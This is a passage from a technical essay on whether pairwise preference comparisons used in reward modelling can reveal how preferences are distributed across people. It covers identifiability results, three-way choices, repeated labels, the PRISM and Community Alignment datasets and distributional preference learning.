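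*Learning Mixtures of Random Utility Models with Features from Incomplete Preferences* (Zhao, Liu and Xia, 2020) treats Plackett–Luce as a special case of random utility models. Each person's utility for a response is a common score plus random noise. The noise is independent across responses, so how far a person departs from the common score on one response doesn't predict how far they depart from it on another. In the example, people whose favourite is A prefer B to C by two to one, as the whole population does. In the reversed-pair population, by contrast, everyone whose favourite is the one-line answer prefers the paragraph to the full page, while only half of the whole population does.

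The developer needs to know how the noise behaves, but the noise doesn't have to follow the Plackett–Luce formula. In the correlated probit model, the developer can't recover the distribution of preferences because the covariances are unknown. If the developer knows them, they can calculate the gap between two average utilities from each win rate. These gaps and the covariances together determine what share of the population holds each ranking.

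### Recovering the 60/40 population

The 60/40 population violates the Plackett–Luce assumption, but only this population could produce its win rates. Everyone ranks B above C, so the only possible rankings are A, B, C; B, A, C; and B, C, A. Only the first puts A above B, so its share is A's win rate over B, 60%. The first two both put A above C, so their combined share is A's win rate over C, which is also 60%. Therefore, nobody holds the ranking B, A, C, and the remaining 40% must hold the ranking B, C, A.

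A developer who used the reward model's scores would get a different answer. If pairs are sampled equally, applying the Plackett–Luce formula to the fitted scores gives a population in which the most common ranking is B, A, C, at about 40%, although nobody holds it. The share of B, C, A falls from 40% to less than 12%. The Bradley–Terry fit loses the right answer, but the developer can recover it from the comparisons just by keeping the win rates and subtracting.

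For three responses, win rates determine the population without further assumptions only if people agree unanimously about some pair or the win rates reach a limit of the triangle inequality. Otherwise, some population with the same win rates includes supporters of all six rankings. Moving equal small shares of that population from the rankings ABC and CBA to ACB and BCA produces a different population with the same win rates, because equal shares of opposite rankings split every comparison evenly.

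### Populations along a line

Subtraction also works for more than three responses if the rankings can be arranged in a sequence where each pair of responses swaps order at most once. Economists call this property single-crossing. In the sequence A, B, C; B, A, C; B, C, A, the first step swaps A and B and the second swaps A and C. A's win rate over B is therefore the share of people whose rankings come before the first swap, and A's win rate over C is the share whose rankings come before the second. Subtracting the first share from the second gives the share of people with the ranking B, A, C. The same subtraction between successive swaps gives the shares of the rankings in longer sequences.

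The method always has at least as many equations as unknowns. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so a sequence has at most n(n − 1)/2 swaps and at most n(n − 1)/2 + 1 rankings. Since the rankings' shares add up to 1, at most n(n − 1)/2 shares are free, and each pair provides one win rate.

*Single-Crossing Random Utility Models* (Apesteguia, Ballester and Lu, 2017) characterises populations of this kind by two properties of their choice probabilities. One of them, Monotonicity, is the condition that adding an option never makes an existing one more likely to be chosen. Testing it requires choices from sets of different sizes, which pairwise comparisons don't provide.

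Such sequences can arise when people judge responses on a shared scale, such as length. Under Black's condition, each person has an ideal point on the scale and likes responses less the further they are from it, which makes preferences single-peaked. The paragraph B is between the one-line answer A and the full page C in length, so nobody ranks B last. This leaves four of the six possible rankings, and they form a single-crossing sequence. The table shows the results of subtraction for both running examples and the 70/30 groups.

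| Ranking | Share | 60/40 | Reversed pair | 70/30 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | $w_{AB}$ | 60% | 50% | 65% |
| B, A, C | $w_{AC}-w_{AB}$ | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| B, C, A | $w_{BC}-w_{AC}$ | 40% | 0% | −4% |
| C, B, A | $1-w_{BC}$ | 0% | 50% | 35% |

The method recovers the reversed-pair population exactly. Fitting the Plackett–Luce model to the same three ties would give each of the six rankings a share of one sixth.

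For the 70/30 groups, the method returns a negative share, so no single-peaked population with B in the middle could have produced their win rates. The method assumes fixed rankings, but members of both groups choose with some randomness, even though their groups' scores follow the order of length.

A developer who didn't know the right order might put A in the middle instead. Subtraction would then give valid shares, with B narrowly the most common favourite. These shares match the second of the two populations compared earlier for these win rates. But if members of the 70/30 groups chose among all three responses by the Luce rule, about 61% would choose A. The win rates are consistent with the wrong order and rule out the right one, so knowing the order isn't enough when choices are noisy.

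For four responses, single-peaked preferences no longer determine the whole distribution. If D is an answer several pages long, eight rankings are single-peaked, which leaves seven free shares but only six win rates. These two populations have the same win rates:

- Half rank the responses B, C, A, D and half rank them C, B, D, A.
- Half rank the responses B, C, D, A and half rank them C, B, A, D.

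Both populations split evenly between B and C and between A and D, and both are unanimous on the other four pairs. People whose favourite is the paragraph rank the longest answer last in the first population and the shortest answer last in the second. No single-crossing sequence contains all four rankings.

Pooled comparisons still determine first-choice shares when preferences are single-peaked. A person then prefers B to C exactly when their favourite is A or B, so B's win rate over C is the combined first-choice share of A and B. For any number of responses, the win rates between neighbours give every first-choice share. Everyone's last choice is at one end of the scale, so the win rate between the two ends gives the share of people who rank each one last.

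### Two types of people

Disagreement may instead come from a few groups whose members share scores but choose with some randomness. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models*, study populations with two types, each of which follows the Bradley–Terry model. If the first type has share p and exponentiated scores a, and the second has exponentiated scores b, the pooled win rate is

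$$w_{ij}=p\,\frac{a_i}{a_i+a_j}+(1-p)\,\frac{b_i}{b_i+b_j}.$$

The developer knows the exact win rate of every pair of responses, but not the sizes of the two groups or who belongs to each. With n responses, each group has n − 1 free scores, so adding p, the share of people in one group, gives 2n − 1 unknowns. Four responses give six win rates for seven unknowns, while five responses give ten win rates for nine unknowns.

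Zhang and colleagues prove that, for five or more responses, the win rates generically determine both sets of scores and the size of each group, but not which group has which label. If the developer already knows that the groups make up 70% and 30%, this ambiguity disappears.

"Generically" means that the exceptions have zero volume in the space of possible parameters, just as a line in a square has zero area. The line has infinitely many points, but a point drawn at random from the square has zero probability of landing on it.

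The proof starts with five responses and rewrites the win-rate equations as polynomials. Every two-type population gives at least two solutions, the true one and the one with the labels swapped. Zhang and colleagues use computer algebra to confirm that one particular population has no others. They also prove that, under suitable conditions, the number of solutions at one point is the same at almost all points. To add a sixth response, they take the solution for the first five as known and rearrange the new equations into a linear system for the sixth response's two scores. The same step works for every further response.

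The theorem allows opposite tastes to cancel because populations with exactly opposite types are among its exceptions. As the earlier example showed, 70/30 groups with opposite scores have the same win rates as a population in which 40% share the larger group's scores and 60% choose at random. Both populations have two types, so the win rates don't determine a unique two-type population. For five responses, five numbers describe a population with opposite types: four score gaps and a group size. The second type's scores follow from the first's. These populations form a five-dimensional set, which has zero volume in the nine-dimensional space of two-type populations, just as a line has zero area in a square. Populations with only one type are exceptions too, since splitting identical people into two groups of any sizes leaves the win rates unchanged.

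Zhang and colleagues consider the exceptions pathological and think it may be justified to assume that they don't occur in practice. That assumption is reasonable for arbitrary scores, but people's tastes in responses often have a common source. Length was the most frequent cause of disagreement in the two datasets of diverging preferences described earlier, and people who want short answers may score responses almost opposite to how people who want long ones do.

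A population close to an exception is also hard to recover from a finite sample. Suppose half the people give five responses the scores 8, 6, 4, 2 and 0, while the other half give them 0, 2.1, 4.2, 6.3 and 8.4. The two types are nearly exact opposites, so every win rate is within about half a percentage point of 50%, the rate for a population that chooses at random. Even with 10,000 labels per pair, sampling error has a standard deviation of half a point. The number of labels needed to detect the types grows without limit as they get closer to being exact opposites. The theorem assumes exact win rates, and Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a developer could estimate the parameters from a reasonable number of comparisons in a reasonable time.

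They also leave open the case of more than two types. With k types and n responses there are kn − 1 unknowns, so recovery requires comparing every pair among at least 2k + 1 responses, which is seven responses for three types and 21 for ten. Even then, having enough equations doesn't guarantee a unique solution. Most preference datasets contain only one pair of responses per prompt, so a developer would have to assume that each type's tastes carry over from one prompt to another.

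The result also depends on how people make errors. In the Mallows model, another common description of noisy rankings, a ranking becomes less likely the more pairs it orders differently from a central ranking. Tatli, Chen and Vinayak (2024) note in *Learning Populations of Preferences via Pairwise Comparison Queries* that earlier work found even mixtures of two Mallows models cannot be identified from pairwise comparisons.

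### People with ideal points

Tatli and colleagues do not assume a fixed number of types. In their setting, every item has a known position in a space of features, every person has an unknown ideal point in the same space, and people always prefer whichever of two items is nearer to their ideal point. Each person answers one question. They aim to learn how many people have ideal points in each region of the space.

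When people's ideals lie on a line, comparing two items shows how many people are on each side of the midpoint between them. If one response has 100 words and another has 400, everyone whose ideal length is below 250 words prefers the first. Comparing several pairs gives the share of people below each midpoint, and subtracting these shares gives the share in each interval. Tatli and colleagues prove that this solution is unique. For a fixed set of pairs, their bound on the estimate's error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of people asked about each pair.

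Knowing the responses' positions removes the ambiguity that single-peaked preferences leave when there are four responses. Suppose A, B, C and D have 10, 100, 400 and 1,000 words. Nobody can rank them B, C, D, A, because preferring B to C requires an ideal length below their midpoint of 250 words, while preferring D to A requires one above their midpoint of 505. The seven remaining single-peaked rankings form a single-crossing sequence.

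However, the result depends on the scale. If people judge length by ratios, so that 100 words is as far from 10 as from 1,000, the midpoint between B and C becomes 200 words and the midpoint between A and D becomes 100. The ranking B, C, D, A is then possible, but C, B, A, D is not. A developer would have to know both the lengths and how people perceive differences between them.

In two or more dimensions, recovery generally fails. Each comparison of two items divides a plane along a line, and three such lines can create seven regions. Recovery means finding the share of the population in each region, but the three win rates and the requirement that the shares add up to 1 give only four independent equations for seven unknowns. Tatli and colleagues show that the problem remains even if everybody is in just two regions. In one of their examples, a population split equally between two regions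 produces the same win rates as one split equally between two others.

Pooled comparisons can be enough to recover the share of each kind of person in a population. The win rates that a population could produce form a solid shape with flat faces. Each region of the space corresponds to one kind of person, whose answers are a corner of the shape. The shares are unique if the observed win rates lie on a face that is a simplex, such as an edge, triangle or tetrahedron, because each point of a simplex is a weighted average of its corners in only one way. For rankings of three responses, the shape has six corners, one per ranking, and eight triangular faces. The win rates of the 60/40 population lie on the edge between the corners for A, B, C and B, C, A, so its shares can be recovered. The win rates of the reversed-pair population lie inside the shape, where different shares can produce the same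 win rates.

Where the condition fails, Tatli and colleagues calculate upper and lower bounds for each region, or choose among the possible solutions with a penalty that favours similar densities in neighbouring regions. The penalty makes the solution unique but not necessarily correct. If the strength of the penalty is fixed, part of their error bound remains however many people answer. That part depends on how far the true population is from being spread over the regions in proportion to their size.

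The exact results also require answers without noise. If people choose the wrong response 10% of the time, a unanimous preference appears as a 90% win rate. A developer who knows the error rate can correct for it, but one who doesn't may mistake errors for minority tastes. Tatli and colleagues tested their method on simulated noisy answers, including one simulation in which each answer had a 1% chance of being reversed.

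### Can the comparisons test the assumption?

Pooled comparisons can refute each of these assumptions. Win rates that fail the log-odds test rule out Plackett–Luce, and a negative share after subtraction rules out the known single-crossing sequence. The two-type model is harder to refute. Five responses give ten win rates for nine unknowns, which leaves only one spare equation to test the model, while ten responses leave 26.

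Passing such a test doesn't confirm an assumption. If an assumption allows only one population for each set of win rates, any other population with the same win rates violates it, and pooled comparisons can't show which population is the real one. For example, three ties pass the tests for both Plackett–Luce and single-peaked preferences, although the two assumptions imply different populations. The 60/40 population is an exception because no other population has the same win rates, but in that case the developer doesn't need the assumption.

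*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) proves a similar limit for a broader class of models. Yes-or-no answers identify the average answer to each question, but they don't identify two other quantities in the model unless everybody agrees. The proof constructs one model in which one of these quantities is zero and another in which it is at its maximum. Mixing the two models gives every value in between without changing the average answer.

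An assumption that developers cannot verify may be harmless if they only want to predict more comparisons of the same kind. Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with a car manufacturer that models how customers' incomes affect their preferences for price and fuel economy. Two sets of parameters predict identical choices between the cars in the example. But the two sets support opposite conclusions about whether richer customers prefer cheaper cars, so the company shouldn't base its pricing on either.

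Knowledge from outside the comparisons can make an assumption more plausible. For example, a developer can measure the length of responses, but this doesn't show whether people judge responses only by length. Tatli and colleagues needed more than one answer per person to test their estimates on real preferences. In a comparison of five shoes, they established the actual distribution from some workers who compared every pair, then estimated it again from other workers who each gave a single answer.

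## What additional data would reveal the distribution?

The reversed-pair population and the uniform population produce the same three ties but have different first-choice shares, so asking each person to pick a favourite from all three answers would distinguish them. Collecting a different kind of label can replace an assumption about the population, but each kind provides only some of the information missing from pooled comparisons.

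### A favourite among three

Suppose a developer knows the win rates of three responses and also knows $f_B$, the share of people who pick B when they see all three. Everyone who prefers B to C holds one of three rankings. Two of them put B first, and the third is A, B, C. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues subtract to isolate the third:

$$p_{ABC}=w_{BC}-f_B.$$

The same step gives the other five shares. The table applies it to the two earlier populations. In both, 65% prefer A to B, 65% prefer B to C and 69% prefer A to C. When choosing from all three options, 65% of the first population pick A, 4% pick B and 31% pick C. In the second population, the shares are 34%, 35% and 31%.

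| Ranking | Share | First population | Second population |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | $w_{BC}-f_B$ | 61% | 30% |
| A, C, B | $w_{CB}-f_C$ | 4% | 4% |
| B, A, C | $w_{AC}-f_A$ | 4% | 35% |
| B, C, A | $w_{CA}-f_C$ | 0% | 0% |
| C, A, B | $w_{AB}-f_A$ | 0% | 31% |
| C, B, A | $w_{BA}-f_B$ | 31% | 0% |

The three win rates and two independent first-choice shares give five equations for the five independent shares of rankings, so this method works for any population with settled rankings. Three-way choices alone give only two of the five equations, so the pairwise comparisons are still needed. A developer can collect both by asking each labeller to pick the best of three responses and then the better of the remaining two, which amounts to a ranking. InstructGPT's labellers gave rankings that contained this information, but using it would have required many people to rank the same responses.

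### Opposite tastes stop cancelling

When people choose with some randomness, the developer may want the distribution of reward functions instead. In the linear model that Chidambaram and colleagues study, a person with weights β picks each response with probability proportional to $e^{\beta\cdot\psi}$, where ψ lists the response's features. Pairs can't reveal the distribution of β, because opposite weights cancel. Chidambaram and colleagues restate a 2012 theorem by the economist Jeremy Fox and colleagues, which says that choices among three or more options do reveal it, even with one choice per person, under four conditions:

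- Extreme weights are rare enough that the distribution's moments (the averages of its powers) determine it. Normal, uniform and exponential distributions all qualify.
- The features of the responses vary freely in every direction around zero.
- The responses a person sees don't depend on that person's weights.
- Each choice set contains at least three responses.

The middle option in a set of three shows why the last condition matters. Let one feature fall by s from A to B and by s again from B to C. A person with weight β then picks B with probability

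$$P(B)=\frac{1}{e^{\beta s}+1+e^{-\beta s}}.$$

Reversing the sign of β swaps the two exponentials and leaves the probability unchanged. In a comparison of two options, people with opposite weights push the result in opposite directions, but here both avoid the middle option, so their effects add up.

The 70/30 groups, whose weights are 2 and −2, produce the same win rates as the population in which 40% have weight 2 and 60% choose at random. Among three responses, however, about 12% of the first population would pick B, against 25% of the second. When s is small, the average probability of picking B is about $\tfrac13-\tfrac19 s^2\,\overline{\beta^2}$, so its shortfall from one third measures the average squared weight, which is 4 in the first population and 1.6 in the second. Pairs already reveal the average weight, so the developer can also calculate the variance. Higher-order terms in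 s involve higher moments, which is why the theorem requires that the moments determine the distribution.

The theorem needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but it assumes that rewards are linear in known features and that everyone's hesitation follows the same formula. Chidambaram and colleagues leave more general reward functions as an open question. The third condition also rules out the common practice of letting people write their own prompts, because those with unusual tastes may ask unusual questions, and the responses they see would then depend on their weights. In a simulation with two exactly opposite personalities, three-way choices improved predictions for both, but the predictions were still much worse than those of models trained with the true types.

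### Best-of-three data for the correlated probit model

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove a similar result for the correlated probit model. The choice shares for every pair and every set of three options determine all the means and covariances, except for the shift and scale that cannot be identified from choices.

The simplest case is one in which all the average utilities are equal, so that every pair is tied. Let $\rho_A$ be the correlation across people between A's lead over B and A's lead over C. A standard formula for the normal distribution then gives

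$$f_A=\frac14+\frac{\arcsin\rho_A}{2\pi}.$$

A's share is one third when $\rho_A$ is ½, which is its value when the utilities are independent and equally variable. The share approaches one half as $\rho_A$ approaches 1, which happens when B and C are nearly identical. It falls to zero when $\rho_A$ is −1 and A always lies between B and C.

For unequal means, the proof is geometric. Once the shift is fixed, the utilities of three responses are a point in a plane, and three lines through the centre divide the plane into six slices, one per ranking. Each win rate gives how far the middle of the normal distribution lies from one line. If the plane is stretched to make the distribution round, the share of the population in each slice determines the angles between the stretched lines. Undoing the stretch then gives the covariances. With more responses, each set of three determines the distribution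 of its utilities up to a scale, and the pairs that different sets share fix those scales relative to each other.

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues' algorithm can estimate every mean and covariance for n responses to within ε, using a number of three-way rankings that grows like n²/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors. No method can improve much on this growth rate, because every pair of responses must appear in at least about log(1/δ)/(4ε²) rankings, where δ is the tolerated probability of failure. With ten responses and ε = δ = 0.05, each pair must appear in at least about 300 rankings, for a total of at least about 4,500 rankings for one prompt.

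The upper bound is far less practical because it contains the factor $\gamma^{-24}$, where every order of any three responses has probability at least γ. Even in the most favourable case, when all six orders are equally likely, this factor is about 4.7 quintillion. The theorem therefore shows how the number of labels needed grows with n and ε, but it gives no usable estimate of that number.

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues took six items that a person had rated or ranked, revealed the order of four, and predicted which of the other two the person preferred. On one simulated population with equal means and strong correlations, a probit model trained on three-way choices was right 79% of the time. A probit model trained on pairs and the logit model were each right 50% of the time. The logit model assumes independent noise, so the four revealed items don't affect its prediction. The table gives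 median accuracy on some of the real datasets.

| Dataset | Logit | Probit from pairs | Probit from threes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi, everyone ranks every item | 66% | 65% | 68% |
| Jokes | 61% | 59% | 61% |
| MovieLens, films with 50,000 ratings | 59% | 55% | 59% |
| Netflix, films with 150,000 ratings | 61% | 56% | 61% |

Across all 16 combinations of dataset and item features, three-way training of the probit model beat pairwise training by one to five percentage points. It beat the logit model once, did worse once and matched it to the nearest point 14 times. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues call the improvement over logit modest and explain that some items are more popular than others, which any of the models can learn. The probit model trained on pairs did worse than logit because it has to fit correlations that pairwise data don't determine. It estimated some correlations even on simulated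 data that had none, and on correlated data the result depended on the starting values.

Correlations matter more when a developer has to choose several items at once. The logit model's best two-item sushi menu was two kinds of tuna. The three-way probit model replaced one of them with sea urchin, which divides people sharply and appeals to those who care less for tuna. Its menus of two or three items included more people's favourites. A developer who wants a few response styles that together suit most users has the same problem.

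### Four responses

Subtraction stops working at four responses. Let A and B be two good answers, one formal and one casual, and let C and D be two weak answers, again one formal and one casual. Compare these populations:

- Half rank the responses A, B, C, D and half rank them B, A, D, C.
- Half rank the responses A, B, D, C and half rank them B, A, C, D.

In the first population, the people who prefer formal writing in good responses also prefer it in weak ones, while in the second they prefer casual writing in weak ones. When a set includes both good responses, A and B, half the people choose each. When it includes only one of them, everybody chooses that one. When it includes only the weak responses, C and D, half choose each. The two populations therefore choose in the same proportions from all 11 possible sets, and even their complete rankings of any three responses are distributed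 the same way.

The gap grows with the number of responses. A set of k responses supplies k − 1 independent choice shares, so all the sets of two or more that can be drawn from n responses supply $(n-2)2^{n-1}+1$ in total.

| Responses | From pairs | From pairs and threes | From sets of every size | Free shares of rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 6 | 14 | 17 | 23 |
| 5 | 10 | 30 | 49 | 119 |
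| 10 | 45 | 285 | 4,097 | 3,628,799 |

Economists have known for decades that different distributions of preferences can generate identical choices. Lin (2026), in *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility*, credits Peter Fishburn's 1998 work with showing this, and *Random Non-Expected Utility* (2020) refers to a 1986 example by Barberá and Pattanaik. Among the later results Lin reviews, Turansick (2022) found necessary and sufficient conditions for choice data to fit only one distribution. Suleymanov (2024) defined a subclass of distributions that contains exactly one match for any choice data a population could produce. Considering only this subclass makes the answer unique, but the distribution it selects need not be the population's real one.

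The probit theorem avoids the problem only because it assumes normality. Write $s_{ij}$ for the spread across people of the utility gap between responses i and j. The link between a person's taste in good answers and the same person's taste in weak ones is the covariance

$$\mathrm{Cov}(u_A-u_B,\;u_C-u_D)=\tfrac12\big(s_{AD}^2+s_{BC}^2-s_{AC}^2-s_{BD}^2\big).$$

This identity holds for any utilities with finite variances, and each term on the right involves only one pair. If the utilities are normally distributed, choices among three options reveal the spreads, and the formula uses these to calculate how two answers are related, even though no labeller gave both. A probit model would receive identical data from the two populations above, so it would predict the same relationship for both and be wrong about at least one.

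Assumptions of this kind can be strong enough to make pairwise comparisons sufficient. Gul and Pesendorfer proved in 2006 that choices between lotteries determine the distribution of preferences if everyone maximises expected utility. Lin gives a short proof for money prizes that uses only pairwise choices between a fixed lottery and others close to it. Opposite tastes can't cancel out in that case because everyone prefers more money. Accuracy might serve the same purpose for language models if everyone values it. Comparisons that trade a little accuracy for a shorter answer would show what share of people accept each rate of exchange between the two, provided that rewards are linear and people choose without error.

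Lin also shows that such results can easily fail when the model of preferences is generalised. They still hold if people may also dislike disappointment, which adds one parameter per person. Under another generalisation, weighted expected utility, the distribution is identifiable with three prizes but not with four or more. That model also has finitely many parameters, so describing each person with finitely many parameters doesn't guarantee that choices will reveal how preferences are distributed.

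### Several answers from the same person

Two questions are enough to tell the four-response populations apart if the same person answers both. If each labeller chooses between A and B and then between C and D, everyone in the first population chooses formal twice or casual twice, while everyone in the second chooses one of each. The labels are ordinary pairwise comparisons, and the only additional data is a record that both came from the same person.

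If each person has a fixed ranking of the responses, enough comparisons from the same person reveal that person's full ranking, and the developer can then count how many people hold each ranking. If each question can depend on earlier answers, five comparisons per person are always enough to rank four responses, and 22 are enough to rank ten.

Learning a person's preferences takes more data if they don't always make the same choice. Under the linear model, their log-odds of choosing one response over another equal β·d, where β is the person's feature weights and d is the difference in features between the responses. Chidambaram and colleagues show that β has a unique solution if the matrix whose rows are these differences has full rank, meaning that the comparisons cover every direction in which features can vary.

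Recovering a reward with five features takes at least five suitable comparisons per person, and recovering one with 4,096 features takes at least 4,096. Even these minimums assume that the developer knows the person's exact choice probability for every pair, which a single label doesn't give. Chidambaram and colleagues conclude that the number of comparisons needed per person grows without limit as reward models become richer.

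Recovering everyone's weights is more than the distribution requires, however. Code a choice of the first response as +1 and of the second as −1. If each person judges two pairs, with feature differences d and d′, the average product of their two answers is

$$\int\tanh\!\Big(\frac{\beta\cdot d}{2}\Big)\tanh\!\Big(\frac{\beta\cdot d'}{2}\Big)f(\beta)\,d\beta.$$

Replacing β with −β changes the sign of both factors, so the product stays the same and opposed groups reinforce each other, as they do with the middle option among three. Two answers from each of many people therefore provide information about variation that no number of unlinked answers could, even though each answer provides little information about the person who gave it.

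### Repeated questions and the option to abstain

The two questions can also be the same question asked twice. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* studies what a developer can learn about a single pair of responses by repeating the question and by letting people decline to choose. In its model, each person has a probability a of having no preference between the two responses and an average answer m, with answers again coded as +1 or −1. Someone who has no preference but must choose picks at random.

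Three quantities then describe the population. The average answer μ is the average of m, persistent disagreement τ is the variance of m across people, and α is the average of a. Single forced choices reveal only μ, because the win rate is (1 + μ)/2. For the other two, they imply no more than

$$\alpha\le 1-|\mu|,\qquad \tau\le 1-\alpha-\mu^2.$$

A 60% win rate means μ = 0.2, so α can be anything up to 0.8 and τ can be as high as 0.96. A 50% win rate is compatible with three very different distributions of preferences.

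| World | Win rate | Same answer when asked twice | Abstain if allowed | τ | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers between A and B | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Half always choose A, half always choose B | 50% | 100% | 0% | 1 | 0 |
| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 50% | 100% | 0 | 1 |

A developer might average away the disagreement in the first world, offer two versions of the product in the second, and ask users for more detail in the third. Repeats separate the second world from the other two. If $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ are one person's answers to the same question, and the two are independent once the person is fixed, then

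$$\tau=\mathrm{Cov}(Y_1,Y_2)=E[Y_1Y_2]-\mu^2.$$

For a given person, the average of $Y_1Y_2$ is m². Averaging m² over people and subtracting μ² gives τ, the variance of m. τ is also twice the difference between how often two different people disagree and how often one person disagrees with their own earlier answer.

Asking the same person twice distinguishes the 70/30 groups from the population with 60% random choosers. In both populations, two different people disagree about A and B 45% of the time, but a person asked twice gives conflicting answers 21% of the time in the first and 38% in the second. The values of τ are therefore about 0.49 and 0.14.

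Abstention data would distinguish the third world from the first, because α is the share of people who decline to choose. The data wouldn't show why they decline, which may be because they consider the responses equally good, find them impossible to compare, or refuse to judge the topic. Likewise, a high τ shows only that people differ consistently. Labellers with the same values could produce a high τ if some read an ambiguous prompt one way and some another.

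The experiments in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* use only synthetic data, generated from the same model as the proofs. With 512 single labels per question and up to 64 labels of each additional kind, a rule that used both repeats and abstentions reliably identified which of three treatments a question needed. With single labels alone, accuracy was near chance. For one question, with τ and α each at least 0.1 from the decision threshold, the general guarantee requires about 61,000 single labels, 15,000 repeated pairs and 960 labels with an abstention option for 95% confidence. These numbers are sufficient, but the simulations suggest that far fewer may be enough.

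The assumption that a labeller's two answers are independent may also fail. Someone who remembers their first answer may repeat it to appear consistent, which makes wavering look like settled disagreement. If tastes drift between the two sessions, settled disagreement can look like wavering. A developer has to space the sessions far enough apart that people forget the question, but close enough together that they don't change their minds.

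Asking a person the same question repeatedly also cannot replace linking their answers to different questions. In both of the four-response populations, each person always gives the same answer when comparing A with B, and likewise when comparing C with D. Repeats show how consistently people keep to their side on each pair, but not whether the two pairs split the population into the same groups.

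### PRISM and Community Alignment

Public datasets with annotator identifiers already contain linked answers. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries to hold 8,011 conversations with 21 language models in late 2023. Participants wrote their own opening prompt and rated up to four responses, each from a different model, on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The slider's position became a score from 1 to 100, which participants didn't see. The dataset has 68,371 scored responses, and a pseudonymous identifier links each score to a survey of the person's background and values. The sample includes a group of about 300 people in Britain and another in the United States, each matched to census data, but all participants spoke English, and the sample as a whole skews White, Western and educated.

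A set of four scores without ties is one person's complete ranking, so PRISM contains the link that distinguishes the two four-response populations. But because participants wrote their own prompts, each set of responses is normally ranked by only one person. Researchers therefore can't count how a population ranks the same set, and have to assume that tastes carry over from prompt to prompt. Kirk and colleagues also found that some topics were significantly more common among people of particular backgrounds, so the prompts aren't independent of the people, which casts doubt on Fox's third condition.

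Two years later, *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 of the participants. When shown the descriptions of ideal AI behaviour they had written in 2023, 92% agreed that these still reflected their preferences. This supports the idea of stable types, at least for general principles. Specific judgements were less consistent. Participants both rated and ranked four models after talking to them, and the two methods put the same model first in 68.8% of trials, compared with 25% expected by chance. These are not clean repeat measurements, because the formats differ and participants could remember their first judgement. They also don't give a value for τ, because each participant judged only their own conversations.

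The follow-up also tested how much the identifiers helped. In a blind comparison, participants talked to a model fine-tuned on everyone's pooled preferences and to one that also used their own earlier ratings. They rated the personalized model only 1.5 points higher on a 100-point scale. People may differ less than the theory suggests, or PRISM's median of six conversations per person may be too few to show how they differ.

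*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduces Community Alignment, a dataset with more answers per person and several people per prompt. Its 3,603 annotators come from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. They made 233,319 choices, 66% of them in languages other than English. The median annotator took part in 26 conversations and made 67 choices. At least ten people judged the same responses for 2,582 of the prompts.

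In Community Alignment, people chose the best of four responses, so the dataset measures first-choice shares directly. But with ten people, a share near one half has a standard error of 16 percentage points, and nobody reported their second choice. Researchers can use the identifiers to check whether people who choose a brief answer to one prompt also choose brief answers to others. They generally can't recover an individual's reward function, though, because 67 choices can cover at most a few hundred directions among thousands of features. PRISM has fuller rankings, but from only one person per prompt. Counting the preference distribution directly would require many people's complete rankings of the same responses.

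Identifiers also can't reveal a preference that none of the responses satisfies. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the same five countries and found that they differed widely on traditional versus secular values and on security versus self-expression. The 21 language models they tested mostly wrote secular, self-expressive answers in English. When a model produced four responses independently, the set included a traditional one only 15% of the time on average. Without one, someone who wants religious consolation after a loss has to choose among four secular answers, and the choice reflects some other preference. Such response sets fail in practice to meet Fox's second condition, that features vary in every direction.

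For Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues instead asked one model to write a set of responses together that represented diverse values. In their tests, this raised the share of sets with a traditional response to 60%. Models fine-tuned on choices from such sets expressed the intended values more than the original model did in roughly 70% to 90% of comparisons, compared with close to 50% for models trained on independently sampled responses. A language model made the choices in the training data and judged the evaluation, so these figures show that models can learn a given taste from varied responses, but they don't measure how many people have that taste.

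## What do methods that learn several rewards recover?

An ordinary reward model returns one number per response, so it can't record disagreement even when the labels contain it. Researchers have therefore developed methods that learn several rewards at once: a range of scores for each response, a separate model for each type of person, a set of reward functions combined by voting, or one reward for each known group. The reversed-pair population is a useful test case for all of them because many other populations would produce the same three ties.

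### A range of scores for each response

Siththaranjan and colleagues' method, distributional preference learning (DPL), uses the usual pooled comparisons without names but gives each response a distribution of scores rather than a single score. The distribution is meant to show how the score varies with hidden context, such as the labeller's identity. In the mean-and-variance version, the network returns the mean μ and standard deviation σ of a normal distribution of scores for each response. In the categorical version, it returns probabilities for ten evenly spaced scores from 0 to 1.

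To predict a comparison, DPL draws one score for each response, independently of the other, and the higher score wins. In the mean-and-variance version, this gives

$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}}\right).$$

Training maximises the likelihood of the labels, as it does for an ordinary reward model.

Siththaranjan and colleagues first tested DPL on synthetic responses, each represented by a number *a* between 0 and 1. When *a* is below 0.8, everybody's utility is *a*. When *a* is 0.8 or higher, the utility is 2*a* in half of the judgements and zero in the other half. DPL correctly learned wide distributions for the responses above 0.8. It could learn these from comparisons because a response at 0.9 wins half its comparisons against 0.1 and half against 0.7, even though 0.7 always beats 0.1. This pattern would not occur unless the score of the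 response at 0.9 varied widely.

Response A in the 60/40 population has a similar record. It wins 60% of its comparisons against each of B and C, although B always beats C. Bradley–Terry scores can't reproduce these win rates, but categorical DPL can. It could give A a score of 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 with probability 0.4, and give B and C fixed scores in between, with B slightly higher. These scores imply the correct rankings, and any other exact fit must too, because only one population has these win rates.

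The main experiment used HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which labellers judged some pairs of responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The hidden context was therefore the labelling instruction, not a difference between people. Because the type of prompt usually revealed the instruction, Siththaranjan and colleagues had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. GPT-3.5 agreed with the original labeller 63% of the time when both used the same criterion.

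To measure the effect of hidden context, they calculated the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between responses:

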